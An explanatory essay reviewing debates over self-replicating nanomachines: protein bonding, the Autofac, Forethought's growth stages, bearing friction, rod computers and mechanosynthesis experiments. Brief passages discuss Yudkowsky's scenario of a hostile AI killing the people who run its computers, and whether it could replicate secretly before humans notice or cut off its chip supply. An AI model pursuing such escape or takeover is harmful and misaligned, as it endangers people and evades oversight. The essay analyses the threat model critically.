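The blogger titotal, a physicist who simulates crystals, replied in *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* that bacteria are already full of covalent bonds. The protein chain consists almost entirely of them. In one common type of fold, titotal counted roughly 90 per cent covalent bonds and 10 per cent hydrogen bonds, which are weaker attractions between a hydrogen atom and a nearby atom such as oxygen. By titotal's figures, breaking a hydrogen bond takes about 10 kilojoules per mole, or 4 k_BT, and breaking a van der Waals contact usually takes less than 2 k_BT. Thermal noise therefore breaks single weak bonds all the time, and a protein keeps its shape only because it has many of them.

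But titotal's more important point was that assembly often needs weak bonds. An enzyme can release its molecules because it holds them loosely. A tool that gripped its load with covalent bonds would have Smalley's sticky fingers problem, which titotal compared to laying bricks in gloves covered in superglue. Weak bonds also allow many proteins to refold after heat unfolds them.

Yudkowsky answered that a material is only as strong as its weakest link, as when steel beams are joined with Scotch tape. Likewise, the covalent bonds in a protein chain do not help if the folds give way first. He had wanted to give a general audience a simple reason why flesh is weaker than diamond. titotal accepted that diamond is stronger, but objected to statements that proteins are held together by van der Waals forces "rather than" covalent bonds.

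An organic chemist whom titotal quotes corrected both titotal and Yudkowsky. Most proteins in water keep their shape through weak interactions, mainly hydrogen bonds and the tendency of oily parts to cluster away from water. This supports Yudkowsky's general point, although he named the wrong force. But proteins that carry loads, such as collagen and keratin, have covalent strands running their whole length. Counting bonds is also misleading, because a long row of weak bonds can be stronger than one covalent strand. The chemist disagreed with titotal about flexibility. Some small, fully covalent catalysts do an enzyme's job without changing shape much, though they are generally less active.

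Strength and toughness are different properties. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents* pointed out that diamond is hard but brittle. One put the toughness of ordinary diamond at about 2, on a scale where bone scores 2 to 4 and can reach 20 in places because its structure deflects cracks. Diamond made with a very fine internal structure reaches about 27. A carbon machine could therefore be tougher than bone, but it would need a carefully designed structure as well as covalent bonds.

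Strong and weak bonds can also work together. Plants use enzymes to make the building blocks of lignin, which then link up covalently to stiffen wood. Keratin proteins in horn and nails fold first, and then bonds between sulphur atoms fasten them. An engineer could likewise let weak bonds bring the parts together and then use strong bonds to lock them in place. A protein engineer who joined the discussion expected that protein-like molecules with covalently fixed shapes would work over a wider range of temperatures and in more liquids than ordinary proteins. This is much more modest than a diamondoid factory and avoids the superglue problem, but a locked part is hard to recycle. A cell can cut a broken protein into amino acids and reuse them, whereas a broken piece of diamond would have to be taken apart atom by atom.

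It is also unclear how much extra strength would speed up copying. Protein strength does not limit the growth of algae. Stronger machines might spread more easily because they could better survive heat, drying and predators. But they would still have to collect the same amount of carbon and supply energy for the same chemical reactions.

### Cells combined with dry machinery

Some products seem to need conditions that cells cannot provide, such as high temperatures or the absence of water. Computer chips are the main example. Yudkowsky's scenario needs chips, because an AI that killed the people who run its computers would first need another way to make computers. In the LessWrong discussion, he suggested that the AI might take over algae and have them build the hardware, but he did not describe how.

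One proposal is a block with many small tubes and chambers inside. Water would fill most of them, and parts would drift in it as they do in a cell. A few chambers would contain gas or a vacuum, for steps that water would spoil. The machinery in these would be fixed to the walls to keep it from clumping. An assembly head could walk across the surface of the product, laying protein bricks and counting its steps. The count would give its position, so it would not need a stiff arm.

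The critics' objection about leaks and pumping applies to these chambers too, but the energy needed for pumping depends on how many molecules the machine lets in at a time. Emptying a chamber 100 nm on a side against atmospheric pressure takes at least 10^-16 joules, about the energy of 1,200 ATP molecules. If the machine emptied the chamber once for each of the 500 million feedstock molecules in a billion-atom copy of itself, it would use 5×10^-8 joules, about 25 times what the whole copy should take at 100 megajoules per kilogram. If it let in a thousand molecules at a time, pumping would add only 2 or 3 per cent to the energy needed for the copy. So energy does not rule out the design, but the molecules would have to wait in the chamber without reacting with each other, and each batch would have to be almost free of water.

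The step-counting head has a different weakness: it needs instructions for every move, whereas a ribosome needs only the order of the amino acids because the protein folds itself. The head would therefore use more information, and probably more energy, for each part. This might be acceptable for a special product such as a circuit, but it would be a poor way to build the rest of the cell.

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* describes a hypothetical hybrid on a much larger scale. DNA can store about 215 million gigabytes per gram, so a "species" could carry plans for ordinary large machines. Its members would cooperate like ants to build a nuclear power station or a chip plant. According to the essay, the machinery would take longer to double than grey goo, but the living "spores" would multiply very quickly.

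This combination could be fast even if the machinery is slow, as long as the spores can grow without it. Going from 1 gram to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings, or 40 days at one a day. If the power stations and chip plants then took two years to build, that delay would occur only once, not in every generation. But food, disease and predators would limit the spores as they do other organisms. Building from the stored plans would also be harder than storing them. Termites build large mounds by following simple rules, but a chip plant needs very pure materials, exact measurements and thousands of different machines.

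### The Autofac

Fully automated factories need no new biology or chemistry. The engineer Carl Feynman has described one called the Autofac, a metal shed about 1 metre on each side that weighs about 50 kilograms. It contains robot arms and small machine tools, including equipment for drawing wire, winding motors, making screws and grinding ball bearings. The AI that controls it runs mostly in a distant data centre and refers problems it cannot solve to people.

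To make a copy, an operator feeds in about 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts. The Autofac first puts up a second shed against its own, then fills it with machinery. Carl Feynman estimated the copying time from the work of human machinists:

1. A machinist would need about a year to make all the tools in a machine shop. He calculated this from the price of the tools, and a professional machinist agreed.
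2. The Autofac's tools are a fifth of normal size. They move at the same speed over shorter distances, so they finish five times sooner.
3. The Autofac works day and night, which makes it four times faster than a person.
4. Its arms are clumsier than human hands, which doubles the time.

The result is 1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or about five weeks. Freitas and Merkle's mass formula gives about a year and a half for a 50-kilogram replicator. The Autofac draws 3 kilowatts continuously, so making each copy would take about 180 megajoules per kilogram, not counting the energy to make the steel. This is between Freitas's figure for the aerovore and Phoenix's for his nanofactory.

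Copies of copies might become less accurate, because worn tools would make less accurate tools. Mechanics solved this problem between about 1750 and 1840, when they found ways to make precise tools with less precise ones. The Autofac would have to use these methods in every generation. It could also cut steel with hardened steel tools, as machinists did before carbide tools replaced them, and sharpen the tools when they wore down.

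Carl Feynman proposed putting the first Autofac on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic. Ten doublings in a year would produce about a thousand Autofacs, which would start building windmills and a steel mill. Twenty more doublings over the next two years would produce a billion. At 3 kilowatts each, these would need 3 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world now generates. As with Phoenix's nanofactory, the doubling time therefore has to include the time needed to build the power supply.

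### Bought-in parts

The Autofac cannot make its own electronics. Carl Feynman estimates that its inputs are 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, insulation and all the electronics. Even after the Autofacs had their own steel and power, people would still have to supply a "starter pack" of about 1 kilogram for each copy.

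The starter pack is a small part of the weight, but it contains the hardest parts to make. A billion Autofacs would need a million tonnes of packs, half of them in the last five weeks. Once demand exceeded what the pack factories could make, the Autofacs could multiply only as fast as those factories did. The five-week copying time therefore depends on an ample outside supply of packs, and is little guide to how fast a self-sufficient system would grow.

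A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* made a similar objection to the whole essay. Machine shops can make most of the parts of a machine shop, but they spend little time doing it. They buy from the world economy instead, which can reproduce its own equipment much faster than a lone workshop could. The commenter asked why anyone should expect to go straight from no artificial replicator to one that outgrows all of industry. There should first be a stage when a system makes most of itself but still buys some processed materials and parts.

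That stage might add little delay if a few outputs filled the gaps. If every fourth machine shop produced were instead a shop for mining or forestry robots, the number of ordinary shops would grow at three-quarters of its previous rate and take a third longer to double. But the commenter expected a much greater delay, because these robots have so many parts. The commenter also guessed that a machine shop would need about five years to copy itself, even without electronics, high-speed steel or diamond powder. If this is right and Carl Feynman's other factors hold, the Autofac would take six months instead of five weeks.

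The middle stage also affects safety. Another commenter pointed out that people would notice mines, power stations and guarded factories, and so would have more chances to stop a hostile AI than if it could copy itself in a cupboard. The essay replies that somebody could build the first machines secretly or in an ordinary factory, and that exponential growth leaves little time to respond once the machines become obvious. This reply is weaker for machines that need a constant supply of chips, because the supplier could cut them off.

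### Forethought's stages of industrial growth

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note by a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, avoids the problem of bought-in parts by treating the whole economy as the replicator. No single robot would copy itself. Instead, robots and factories of many kinds would together make more robots and factories. Forethought expects this to happen in three stages:

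- **AI-directed human labour.** AI systems would advise workers and organise firms, which might raise physical output about tenfold.
- **Autonomous robot factories.** Robots would replace human workers and begin to build more robots. The first doublings might take about a year each.
- **Nanotechnology.** Very small machines would build larger things, and doubling might take only days or weeks.

The estimate of one year comes from two calculations. In the first, American factories each year produce goods worth about half as much as their own buildings and equipment, so they could double these in about two years if they made nothing else. Better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less. The second starts with a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year. It would pay for itself in five months, but the factories that build robots also have to double,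 which raises the estimate to between one and two years before allowing for savings from AI. In an appendix on its newsletter site, Forethought settles on "a few years". The number of robots in the world took six years to double most recently.

The doublings would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought guesses from price trends in other industries that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. The table shows how much this range matters for cutting the doubling time from one year to about six days, which requires the growth rate to double six times.

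| Robot doublings before the growth rate doubles | Increase in the number of robots | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 times | 2 years |
| 3 | about 260,000 times | 6 years |
| 5 | about 1 billion times | 10 years |

With the slowest learning, the Earth would fill up with robots first. There are already more than 4 million industrial robots, and a billion times as many, at 100 kilograms each, would weigh several hundred times as much as all the carbon in living things. With the middle figure for learning, the robots would weigh about 100 billion tonnes, less than a fifth of that carbon. The price trends also come from industries that grew over decades, and nobody knows whether they would continue if each doubling left only days to test new designs.

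Forethought looked at animals with brains to estimate how fast the doublings could become. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Forethought takes this as evidence that replicators capable of complex behaviour could double in days or weeks.

The comparison ignores that flies and rats eat material in which other organisms have already made the sugars, fats and amino acids. A machine that fed on rock and air would have to make all its materials itself. By a rough estimate, it takes 1 megajoule to produce a kilogram of an animal that grows on ready-made food, and 100 to produce a kilogram of industrial machinery. With the same power per kilogram, a replicator that doubled in six weeks on prepared food would need more than eleven years on raw materials. Duckweed is a partial answer to this objection because it makes its own food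 and can double in less than two days, but it does not have to smelt metal.

The doubling time is roughly the energy needed to make a kilogram of equipment divided by the power a kilogram of equipment uses. Today's industrial equipment uses perhaps 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so if making a kilogram takes 100 megajoules, doubling would take between four months and three years. Doubling in a week would require about 165 watts per kilogram, with all of that power going into making new equipment.

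## Whether heat, friction and sticking defeat stiff machines

A replicator must put most of its power into building. Drexler's machines run dry, so they avoid the drag of water, but their parts lose some energy as heat when they slide and turn against each other. Friction limits how fast one machine can run, and heat limits how many can run side by side. Parts can also stick together or wear out. Drexler calculated that good design could deal with all these problems. His critics think he assumed parts that were too perfect and studied them too much in isolation.

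### How a moving part loses energy

The atoms in a solid always vibrate, and the vibrations travel through it as waves called phonons. Friction between clean, dry parts mostly turns orderly motion into phonons, which are a form of heat.

When one surface slides over another, its atoms push on the atoms opposite as they pass. At 1 metre a second, an atom sliding over atoms 0.25 nm apart makes 4 billion pushes a second. Each push sends a faint sound wave into the solid, which carries energy away. Phonons already in the solid also bounce off the moving surface and slow it down, as air molecules would. At speeds far below that of sound, this drag is proportional to speed. A machine running ten times slower therefore loses a tenth as much energy per operation and gives off a hundredth as much heat per second.

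Parts that only bend or stretch lose energy too. Lifshitz (2002), in *Phonon-mediated dissipation in micro- and nano-mechanical systems*, separates the energy that leaks into the surroundings from the energy that spreads among the vibrations inside the part. Two of the internal losses are important here:

- **Thermoelastic damping.** When a part bends, the squeezed side warms and the stretched side cools. Heat flows between the two sides, and the part cannot recover that energy.
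- **Akhiezer damping.** Strain changes the frequency of some phonons more than others, which briefly puts them at different temperatures. Energy is lost as the temperatures even out.

Akhiezer damping happens even in a perfect crystal, so better workmanship cannot eliminate it. Engineers describe such losses by the quality factor Q, which is 2π times the energy stored in a vibration divided by the energy lost per cycle. In silicon or diamond at room temperature, Akhiezer damping limits Q times frequency to a few times 10^13 hertz. At 1 gigahertz (GHz), or a billion cycles a second, a part could lose as little as one part in 5,000 of its energy per cycle. The exact limit depends on the direction and type of vibration. Iyer and Candler (2016) calculated this dependence for silicon in *Mode- and Direction-Dependent Akhiezer Damping in Single-Crystal Silicon Resonators*.

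Real parts also lose energy at their supports and surfaces, as covered in a review of nanoscale vibrating devices by Bachtold, Moser and Dykman (2022). Simulations in *Akhiezer damping in nanostructures* (Kunal and Aluru, 2011) showed that surfaces have a large effect on the rate of loss. Smaller parts have a larger share of their atoms at the surface.

### Why mismatched surfaces slide easily

Drexler's bearing with sixfold and fourteenfold patterns turns easily because its bumps never all drop into hollows at once. Two flat surfaces slide easily over each other for the same reason if their atoms are spaced differently. Freitas and Merkle date Drexler's analysis to 1987, five years before *Nanosystems*.

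Stiffness helps as well. A flexible part can catch on a bump, bend, and then snap forward, and most of the energy stored in the bend turns into heat. A stiff part rides smoothly over the bump and gets back on the way down most of what it spent on the way up. If the bumps have height u (in energy) and spacing a, a part of stiffness k slides without snapping as long as

k > 2π²u/a²

A part with a stiffness of 10 N/m slides smoothly over energy barriers spaced 0.25 nm apart if they are no higher than about 8 k_BT. For a part a tenth as stiff, the limit is about 0.8 k_BT.

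Experiments support the principle. In 2004 physicists at Leiden University dragged a flake of graphite across a graphite surface. Friction was high when the two patterns of atoms lined up, which happened every 60 degrees of rotation, and almost vanished at angles in between. Most surfaces are much less regular. Nanowerk's *Friction at the nanoscale* compares an apparently smooth surface to a mountain range, in which only the highest peaks touch the opposite surface.

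However, a part that starts moving easily may still lose energy quickly once it is moving. In simulations of nanotubes sliding inside each other, researchers found no general link between the force needed to start the motion and how quickly the tubes then lost energy. Defects in the tubes greatly increased the loss by setting off slow vibrations.

### Friction in simulated and real bearings

The obvious way to measure friction in a simulation is to spin a part and watch it slow down. But a good bearing may take longer to slow down than a computer can simulate, and thermal noise keeps changing its speed in the meantime. Hogg, Moses and Allis (2017), in *Evaluating the friction of rotary joints in molecular machines*, turned the noise to their advantage. The atoms that slow a bearing are the same ones that kick it at random, so the size of the kicks reveals the drag. This relation is the fluctuation–dissipation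 theorem. For a bearing it is

σ² = 2k_BT × c

where c is the drag coefficient and σ² is the rate at which the kicks add to the variance of the bearing's angular momentum. The drag torque is c times the angular speed ω, and the heat given off per second is cω².

The researchers warmed each simulated bearing to 300 K, set it spinning, isolated it from outside heat and recorded its angular momentum at short intervals. They then found the value of σ that best fitted the changes. A tenth of a nanosecond of simulation was enough to do this for the nanotubes, although they would take nearly 3 nanoseconds to lose most of their spin.

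They tested two bearings. The first was a carbon nanotube of 882 atoms turning inside a slightly shorter one of 1,120 atoms. The second was a hypothetical rotor in a diamondoid housing. The rotor turns around single bonds next to carbon–carbon triple bonds and has no sliding surfaces. The last column of the table is calculated from the bearings' drag coefficients.

| Bearing | Drag coefficient (kg m²/s) | Energy lost per turn at a billion turns a second |
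|---|---|---|
| Nested nanotubes | 2.4×10^-33 | 0.02 k_BT |
| Single-bond rotor | 2×10^-35 | 0.0002 k_BT |

The nanotube result agreed with earlier simulations that used other methods. Both losses are small for a single bearing, but a machine has many bearings. Suppose an assembly arm has 100 nanotube bearings, and each turns 100 times for every atom the arm places. At a million atoms a second, friction would dissipate about 23 k_BT per atom placed. Freitas allowed 100 megajoules per kilogram for building an aerovore, or about 480 k_BT per carbon atom, so friction would use 5 per cent of that allowance. If friction in the bearings were 100 times higher, it would use almost five times the allowance. To reduce the loss, the arm could run 100 times slower or use single-bond rotors.

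Each of those rotors hangs on single bonds and could carry only a few billionths of a newton. Nobody has built one in a diamondoid housing. In the nearest experiment that Hogg and colleagues cite, other researchers forced a crowded bond in a molecule on a surface to rotate, which took 5×10^-20 joules, or 12 k_BT. A well-designed machine could recover much of that energy, so the figure is an upper limit on the loss, but it is far above the simulated loss. The simulations held some atoms fixed, and the nanotube model left out any loss in the housing. Jones had criticised earlier simulations for the same kind of idealisation.

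Physicists have tested how real nested nanotubes slide. In 2000 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, attached a probe to the inner tubes of a nanotube with many walls and repeatedly pulled them out and let them go. Van der Waals attraction drew them back in, and an electron microscope showed no wear. In 2013 a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing pulled the inner tube out of double-walled nanotubes up to a centimetre long. The friction was only about a billionth of a newton and hardly changed with length, which suggests that most of it came from the ends of the tubes. These results are good evidence against sticking and wear in dry nanotube bearings. But the tubes moved slowly, so the results are only weak evidence about drag at a billion turns a second.

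### Muireall's critique

According to the forum writer Muireall, stiffness separates Drexler's machines from cells. Without enough of it, materials would have to drift into place and each step would succeed only some of the time. The designer would also need other machines for repair and recycling, as in a cell. Muireall also listed reasons to doubt that Drexler's assemblies would be stiff or slippery enough, and expanded the list in January 2023. These objections rest on very different kinds of support.

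| Objection | Support for it |
|---|---|
| The best real bearings have far more friction than Drexler estimated | comparison with published simulations and measurements |
| Akhiezer damping limits how little energy stiff parts can lose | calculation |
| Shafts twist too easily | rough estimate |
| Arm and workpiece shake relative to each other | physical reasoning, with no worked assembly |
| Contacts between separate parts leak vibrations | physical reasoning, with no worked assembly |
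| Edges add friction | observation that is hard to turn into a calculation |
| Electrical effects at surfaces alter the behaviour of parts | conjecture |

The critic said the gap in bearing friction was "orders of magnitude" and gave nested nanotubes as the example. The single-bond rotor narrows that gap by about two orders of magnitude, at least in simulation. The Tsinghua result fits the objection about edges, since short tubes also have ends. Parts could still be very efficient if anyone could reach the Akhiezer limit, as the critic agreed.

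The critic thought that nanotubes might be about 100 times stiffer against twisting than the motors of bacteria, but that designers would struggle to go further. How much this matters depends on the shape of the part. A solid diamond shaft 1 nm thick and 10 nm long would twist back and forth by about 1.7 degrees at room temperature. That would move the tip of a 10 nm crank by 0.3 nm, or two bond lengths, which is far too much for placing atoms. If the shaft were 2 nm thick, the tip would move only 0.07 nm. Width has a similar effect on bending. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives a thermal displacement of 0.10 nm for a diamondoid rod 10 nm long and 0.3 nm wide, but only 0.01 nm for one 1 nm wide. So Drexler's smallest parts are the most vulnerable, and thicker ones would make the machine larger and slower.

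The shaking of whole assemblies is a more serious problem, because a long object magnifies any tilt at its base. If a point on a workpiece 100 nm from its mounting must stay steady to within 0.02 nm, the mounting can rock by only 0.0002 radians. Supports 30 nm from the pivot would need a combined stiffness of about 115 N/m, which several stiff contacts could provide, while supports 10 nm from the pivot would need about 1,000 N/m. Wide bases and short arms therefore help a great deal, but the same calculation applies to every joint between the tool and the workpiece. *Nanosystems* deals mainly with single components and the surfaces where they meet, and nobody has published a simulation of a complete arm, mounting and workpiece that would settle the matter.

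The electrical objection concerns piezoelectricity, in which a material produces a voltage when squeezed and changes shape under a voltage. The critic suggested that surface effects could make almost any nanoscale part about as piezoelectric as the materials used for this property in industry. This might make a part stiffer or softer than Drexler assumed. The effect is difficult to test by simulation because quantum calculations of even simple electrical properties are only accurate to a few per cent.

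The critic thought artificial systems might make the kinds of things that cells make, with perhaps 100 times the productivity. It seemed much harder to make many other kinds of product or to work much faster, but the critic did not conclude that nanotechnology would fail.

### The rod computer at 1 GHz

In a forum exchange, this critic and a defender of *Nanosystems* looked more closely at Drexler's sliding-rod computer, running at 1 GHz. Drexler claimed, as Rintamaki lists, that each gate would lose less than 10^-21 joules (about a quarter of k_BT) per switch. The critic applied the fluctuation–dissipation theorem to Drexler's figures for energy loss and found that thermal noise would typically move a rod by about 0.7 nm in each cycle, which is about the displacement that produces a wrong answer.

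Thermal noise is a concern because, by a simple estimate, it moves a free rod about as fast as the computer does. A diamond rod 1 nm square and 20 nm long has a mass of 7×10^-23 kilograms, and thermal noise gives it a typical speed along its length of about 8 metres a second. The computer has to move the rod at 7 metres a second to slide it 0.7 nm in a tenth of a nanosecond.

The defender answered that the rods are not free, because alignment knobs stop them at each end of their travel and springs press them against the stops. The defender assumed a contact stiffness of 40 N/m, about a tenth of the stiffness of a carbon–carbon bond. Thermal noise would then move the rod by only 0.01 nm. Pushing it 0.17 nm out of place would take about 140 k_BT, as much energy as breaking a carbon–carbon bond.

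The critic accepted that noise would not push the rods 0.7 nm out of place if the mechanism worked as Drexler described, and turned to whether it could work with so little drag. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum to the random force on a part that a mechanism holds in position:

Δx × ΔF ≥ (ħ/2) × B

Here Δx is the uncertainty in position, ΔF is the random force, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and B is how fast the mechanism responds. The defender assumed a B of 10 GHz and a Δx of 0.7 nm, and calculated a force of about 10^-15 newtons, a millionth of the force that drives the rods. The critic replied that the mechanism must respond at about 100 GHz and hold the rod to within 0.07 nm, which makes the minimum force 100 times larger.

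That is still much too weak to dislodge a rod, but it is only a few times weaker than the thermal noise that goes with Drexler's claimed drag. The critic thought this showed the claimed drag was implausibly low, because a warm machine full of rubbing, colliding rods should be far noisier than the quantum minimum. The critic also calculated that the claimed loss was at the Akhiezer limit for flawless diamond, and expected real rods to do about 1,000 times worse. A later follow-up put the minimum loss at 100 to 1,000 times Drexler's figure.

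The defender was right about position, and the critic probably had the stronger argument about drag, although the factor of 1,000 is an estimate for sliding rods in general, not a simulation of these rods. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* estimates that rod computers give off about 10^12 watts per cubic metre at 1 GHz. At that rate, a computer 1 micron across, surrounded by water, would warm up by about 0.14 °C. With 1,000 times as much drag, it would warm up by 140 °C, making it too hot for use in the body. Running it at a tenth of the speed would reduce the rise to 1.4 °C.

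Larger parts would also reduce errors. Merkle (1991), in *Reliability of nanocomputers*, explained that the original error rate of one in 10^12 was only a design target. Parts twice as big are twice as stiff, and by the usual formula for thermal noise, doubling the stiffness alone would cut the rate to about one in 10^24. The critic agreed that rod computers would work if designers kept making them larger and slower, but noted that larger parts need more power and vibrate at lower frequencies. He or she also doubted that such a computer could compete with transistors. A replicator might not need a computer that competitive, since Merkle's own assembler has none.

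### Sticking and wear

Van der Waals attraction is strong between flat surfaces in close contact. For two smooth faces 10 nm square, the energy needed to separate them is more than 2,000 k_BT, so thermal noise would never pull them apart. But the attraction acts at right angles to the surface and resists sliding only if the area of contact changes, which it doesn't when a shaft turns in a sleeve. Parts that have to separate, such as a finished block leaving its mould, are harder, because the machine has to supply the energy to pull them apart and catch the part when it comes free.

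Chemical bonds are a greater danger than attraction. Two bare diamond surfaces could weld together, so designers cover them with hydrogen atoms, which leave no free bonds. *Nanosystems*, quoted in Foresight Institute's *Towards frictionless nanomachines*, argues that dry bearings with atomically exact surfaces need not wear out or seize up. Ordinary bearings wear because their high points scrape off. With no high points, an atomically smooth bearing stays intact until something, such as radiation or a stray reactive molecule, breaks a bond.

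Stray molecules are hard to avoid. If a single water molecule got into an empty chamber 100 nm on a side and did not stick to a wall, it would hit each square nanometre of the surface about 150,000 times a second, so it would soon hit any weak spot. A sealed machine therefore needs both a very good filter and some surface inside that traps stray molecules harmlessly.

Engineers have tested versions of the main remedies, though never in a diamondoid machine:

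| Remedy | Nearest test | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Matched surfaces | graphite flakes and nested nanotubes | very low friction and no visible wear, at low speed |
| Small vibrations | microscope tip on a salt crystal | friction fell 100-fold |
| Sealed, dry interior | motion sensors in phones | they run for years, but their parts are microns wide and mostly flex instead of sliding |
| Soft outer coating | polymer-coated drug particles | fewer proteins stick, but some still do |

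In the vibration test, physicists at the University of Basel gently shook the contact at right angles to the surface. Foresight Institute reports that a second group, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, used electric fields to control friction in a similar set-up. Both methods would need a power supply at each contact, so they suit a few troublesome joints better than a whole factory.

A machine that works in the body faces the hardest conditions. Physics World's *Friction at the nano-scale* warned in 2005 that nobody knew whether nanoscale structures could be made mechanically and chemically tough enough to survive there. A nanofactory avoids most of this because its operators can choose what touches it, but a free-living replicator's filters would be constantly exposed to water, oxygen and dust.

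### Cooling a nanofactory

Friction is only one source of heat. The forum contributor rcarlberg, in *What About Waste Heat?*, pointed out that forming bonds also releases energy, and complained that *Nanosystems* mentioned the effect of waste heat on manufacturing only once, and briefly. A factory with one arm in every cube 200 nm on a side, each forming a million carbon–carbon bonds a second, would give off about 70 watts per cubic centimetre if all the bond energy turned into heat. The difficulty comes from packing so many arms together, since a single arm is so small that heat would escape quickly and it would hardly warm up.

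Phoenix's nanofactory has a much lower power density, since its 200 kilowatts come from a box about a metre wide. His ice-carrying coolant absorbs about 100 kilojoules per litre. Plain water warming by 10 °C could remove the same heat at nearly 5 litres a second, which ordinary pumps can easily handle. Refreezing the coolant's ice in a room at 25 °C takes at least 18 kilowatts, and real refrigerators need several times that minimum. In the comments on selenite0's post, Phoenix recommended thermionic coolers, which carry heat away by driving electrons across a gap.

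Drexler's limit is far more ambitious: he calculated that a cooling system could remove 100 kilowatts from a cubic centimetre at room temperature. With Phoenix's coolant, this would take a litre of fluid a second through each cubic centimetre. If channels took up half of the cube's cross-section, the fluid would have to flow at 20 metres a second. Even this much cooling would not be enough for a solid block of rod computers running at 1 GHz, which would give off a megawatt per cubic centimetre by the estimate in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*. Designers would have to spread the computers out or slow them down.

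Extra friction would slow the copying before it stopped the factory from working. If friction produced all the heat in Phoenix's factory and was 100 times greater than he planned, the machinery would have to run at a tenth of the planned speed for the same cooling system to remove the heat. The factory would then take four or five days to copy itself instead of 9 to 12 hours.

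## Whether machines can place atoms reliably

Until recently, nearly all the evidence on whether machines can place atoms reliably came from computer simulations. In 2025 and 2026, CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, reported experiments in which tool molecules used mechanical force to remove single atoms from silicon and build small carbon structures on it. About 90% of attempts to add carbon succeeded on a carefully prepared surface at 4 K. This is a large advance on earlier work, but building a billion-atom machine would require a success rate much closer to 100%.

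### The simulated germanium tool

Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues put much of their early effort into a tool for placing two carbon atoms at once on diamond. Its body is three fused cages of adamantane, the smallest of the hydrocarbons called diamondoids. Two germanium atoms at the corners hold the carbon pair. Germanium bonds to carbon less strongly than carbon does, so the pair should detach more easily. Zyvex Labs' patent *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture* describes how to make the tool. Chemists would produce the tips in bulk and attach them upside down to a surface. They would then grow a diamond crystal around each tip as a handle and break the crystal off the surface with the tip attached.

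In 2004 David Mann, Freitas, Merkle and a colleague simulated the tool with density functional theory, a standard way of approximating the quantum mechanics of a group of atoms. When the tool touched the diamond, the energy fell by about 3 electronvolts (eV). One eV is about 39 k_BT at room temperature. Pulling the tool away took about 5 eV, which an arm could supply by force.

Pulling the tool away could break either its bonds to the carbon pair or the pair's bonds to the diamond. Taking the pair back up took about 1 eV less energy than leaving it on the diamond. In simulations of the atoms' motion, the germanium tool failed to deposit the pair four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools would also fuse if they met tip to tip, and a tool that touched another's side would pull off hydrogen atoms and stop being reactive.

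A larger study in 2006, *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III*, compared silicon, germanium and tin versions of the tool. According to Foresight Institute's *Diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200-atom surface*, the team used more than 100,000 hours of processor time and found that the germanium tool did place the carbon pair, both at room temperature and at 80 K. titotal found it odd that the atoms would reliably end up in the higher-energy arrangement. This is possible, because which bond breaks depends on how the pull stretches each bond as well as on the final energies. But the two studies gave very different success rates for the same tool, so only an experiment could show how reliable it is.

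Freitas and Merkle went on to plan a complete set of tools. Their largest project proposed 65 reaction sequences for building both diamond and copies of the tools, according to *mechanosynthetic build sequences*, a page of notes on GitHub. One problem was that carbon atoms sometimes formed rings of five, which do not fit the diamond pattern.

### Moriarty's objections and experiments

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, uses probe microscopes to move single molecules on silicon. In a written debate with Phoenix that began in 2004, he argued that even the first reaction in the diamond scheme was close to impossible in practice. One tool was supposed to strip hydrogen from another, and he asked how an experimenter would use the first tool to find the second. He also knew that microscope tips were unreliable. Getting a good one took a lot of time and patience, and the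 molecule he was trying to push often stuck to it permanently.

The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* reports that Moriarty also objected to one of the two proposed ways of making the germanium tool, and that Freitas was discussing Moriarty's points with him privately. The two later became partners, and Moriarty's group became the only experimental team in the Nanofactory Collaboration.

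The group started on diamond in 2008. Ten months later it had only a few poor images from an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between a tip and a surface. Moriarty later gave titotal two reasons why diamond was so difficult. On silicon, an experimenter can repair a damaged tip with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the experimenter has to repair the tip on a piece of metal and then bring it back. Good diamond surfaces also take a lot of work to prepare, whereas silicon only needs heating to about 1,200 °C with an electric current.

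The group switched to silicon, where it used a tip to operate a mechanical switch made of surface atoms. Its experience shows that the diamond experiment is difficult, but the group never got as far as trying the germanium tool on diamond, so it did not test whether the reaction works.

### Tool molecules and the inverted microscope

Papers on building diamond this way stopped appearing in 2011. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025), a blog post by a researcher at CBN Nano Technologies, explains that patent applications took their place. The company has funding from the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, and Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main experimental papers.

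The company's first paper, in August 2025, was about designing tool molecules that stand up on silicon. Its example is a germanium atom with four short arms, each a carbon atom with iodine on the end. Three arms bond to the surface and the fourth points away. Removing the last iodine atom exposes a reactive group of one carbon and two hydrogen atoms, almost the smallest piece of carbon a tool could deliver. The researchers listed six design rules, including that the molecule should have "loose legs" and a rigid body, and that the legs should match the spacing of the surface atoms.

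In an ordinary STM, the experimenter rarely knows how the atoms at the tip of the probe are arranged, and the arrangement can change whenever the probe touches something. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that addresses this problem by swapping the roles of probe and surface. The probe is a silicon pyramid 200 microns tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C for five minutes blunts it and leaves a clean, flat top tens of nanometres across. Tool molecules are scattered across the silicon surface opposite.

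Each upright molecule is much sharper than the pyramid, so it acts as the microscope's tip and produces an image of the pyramid's flat top, where the researchers build. Moving to another molecule is like fitting a new tip, except that they know what the new tip is made of and can return to the same atoms at once. This answers Moriarty's question about finding one reactant with the other, because the tool also locates the target.

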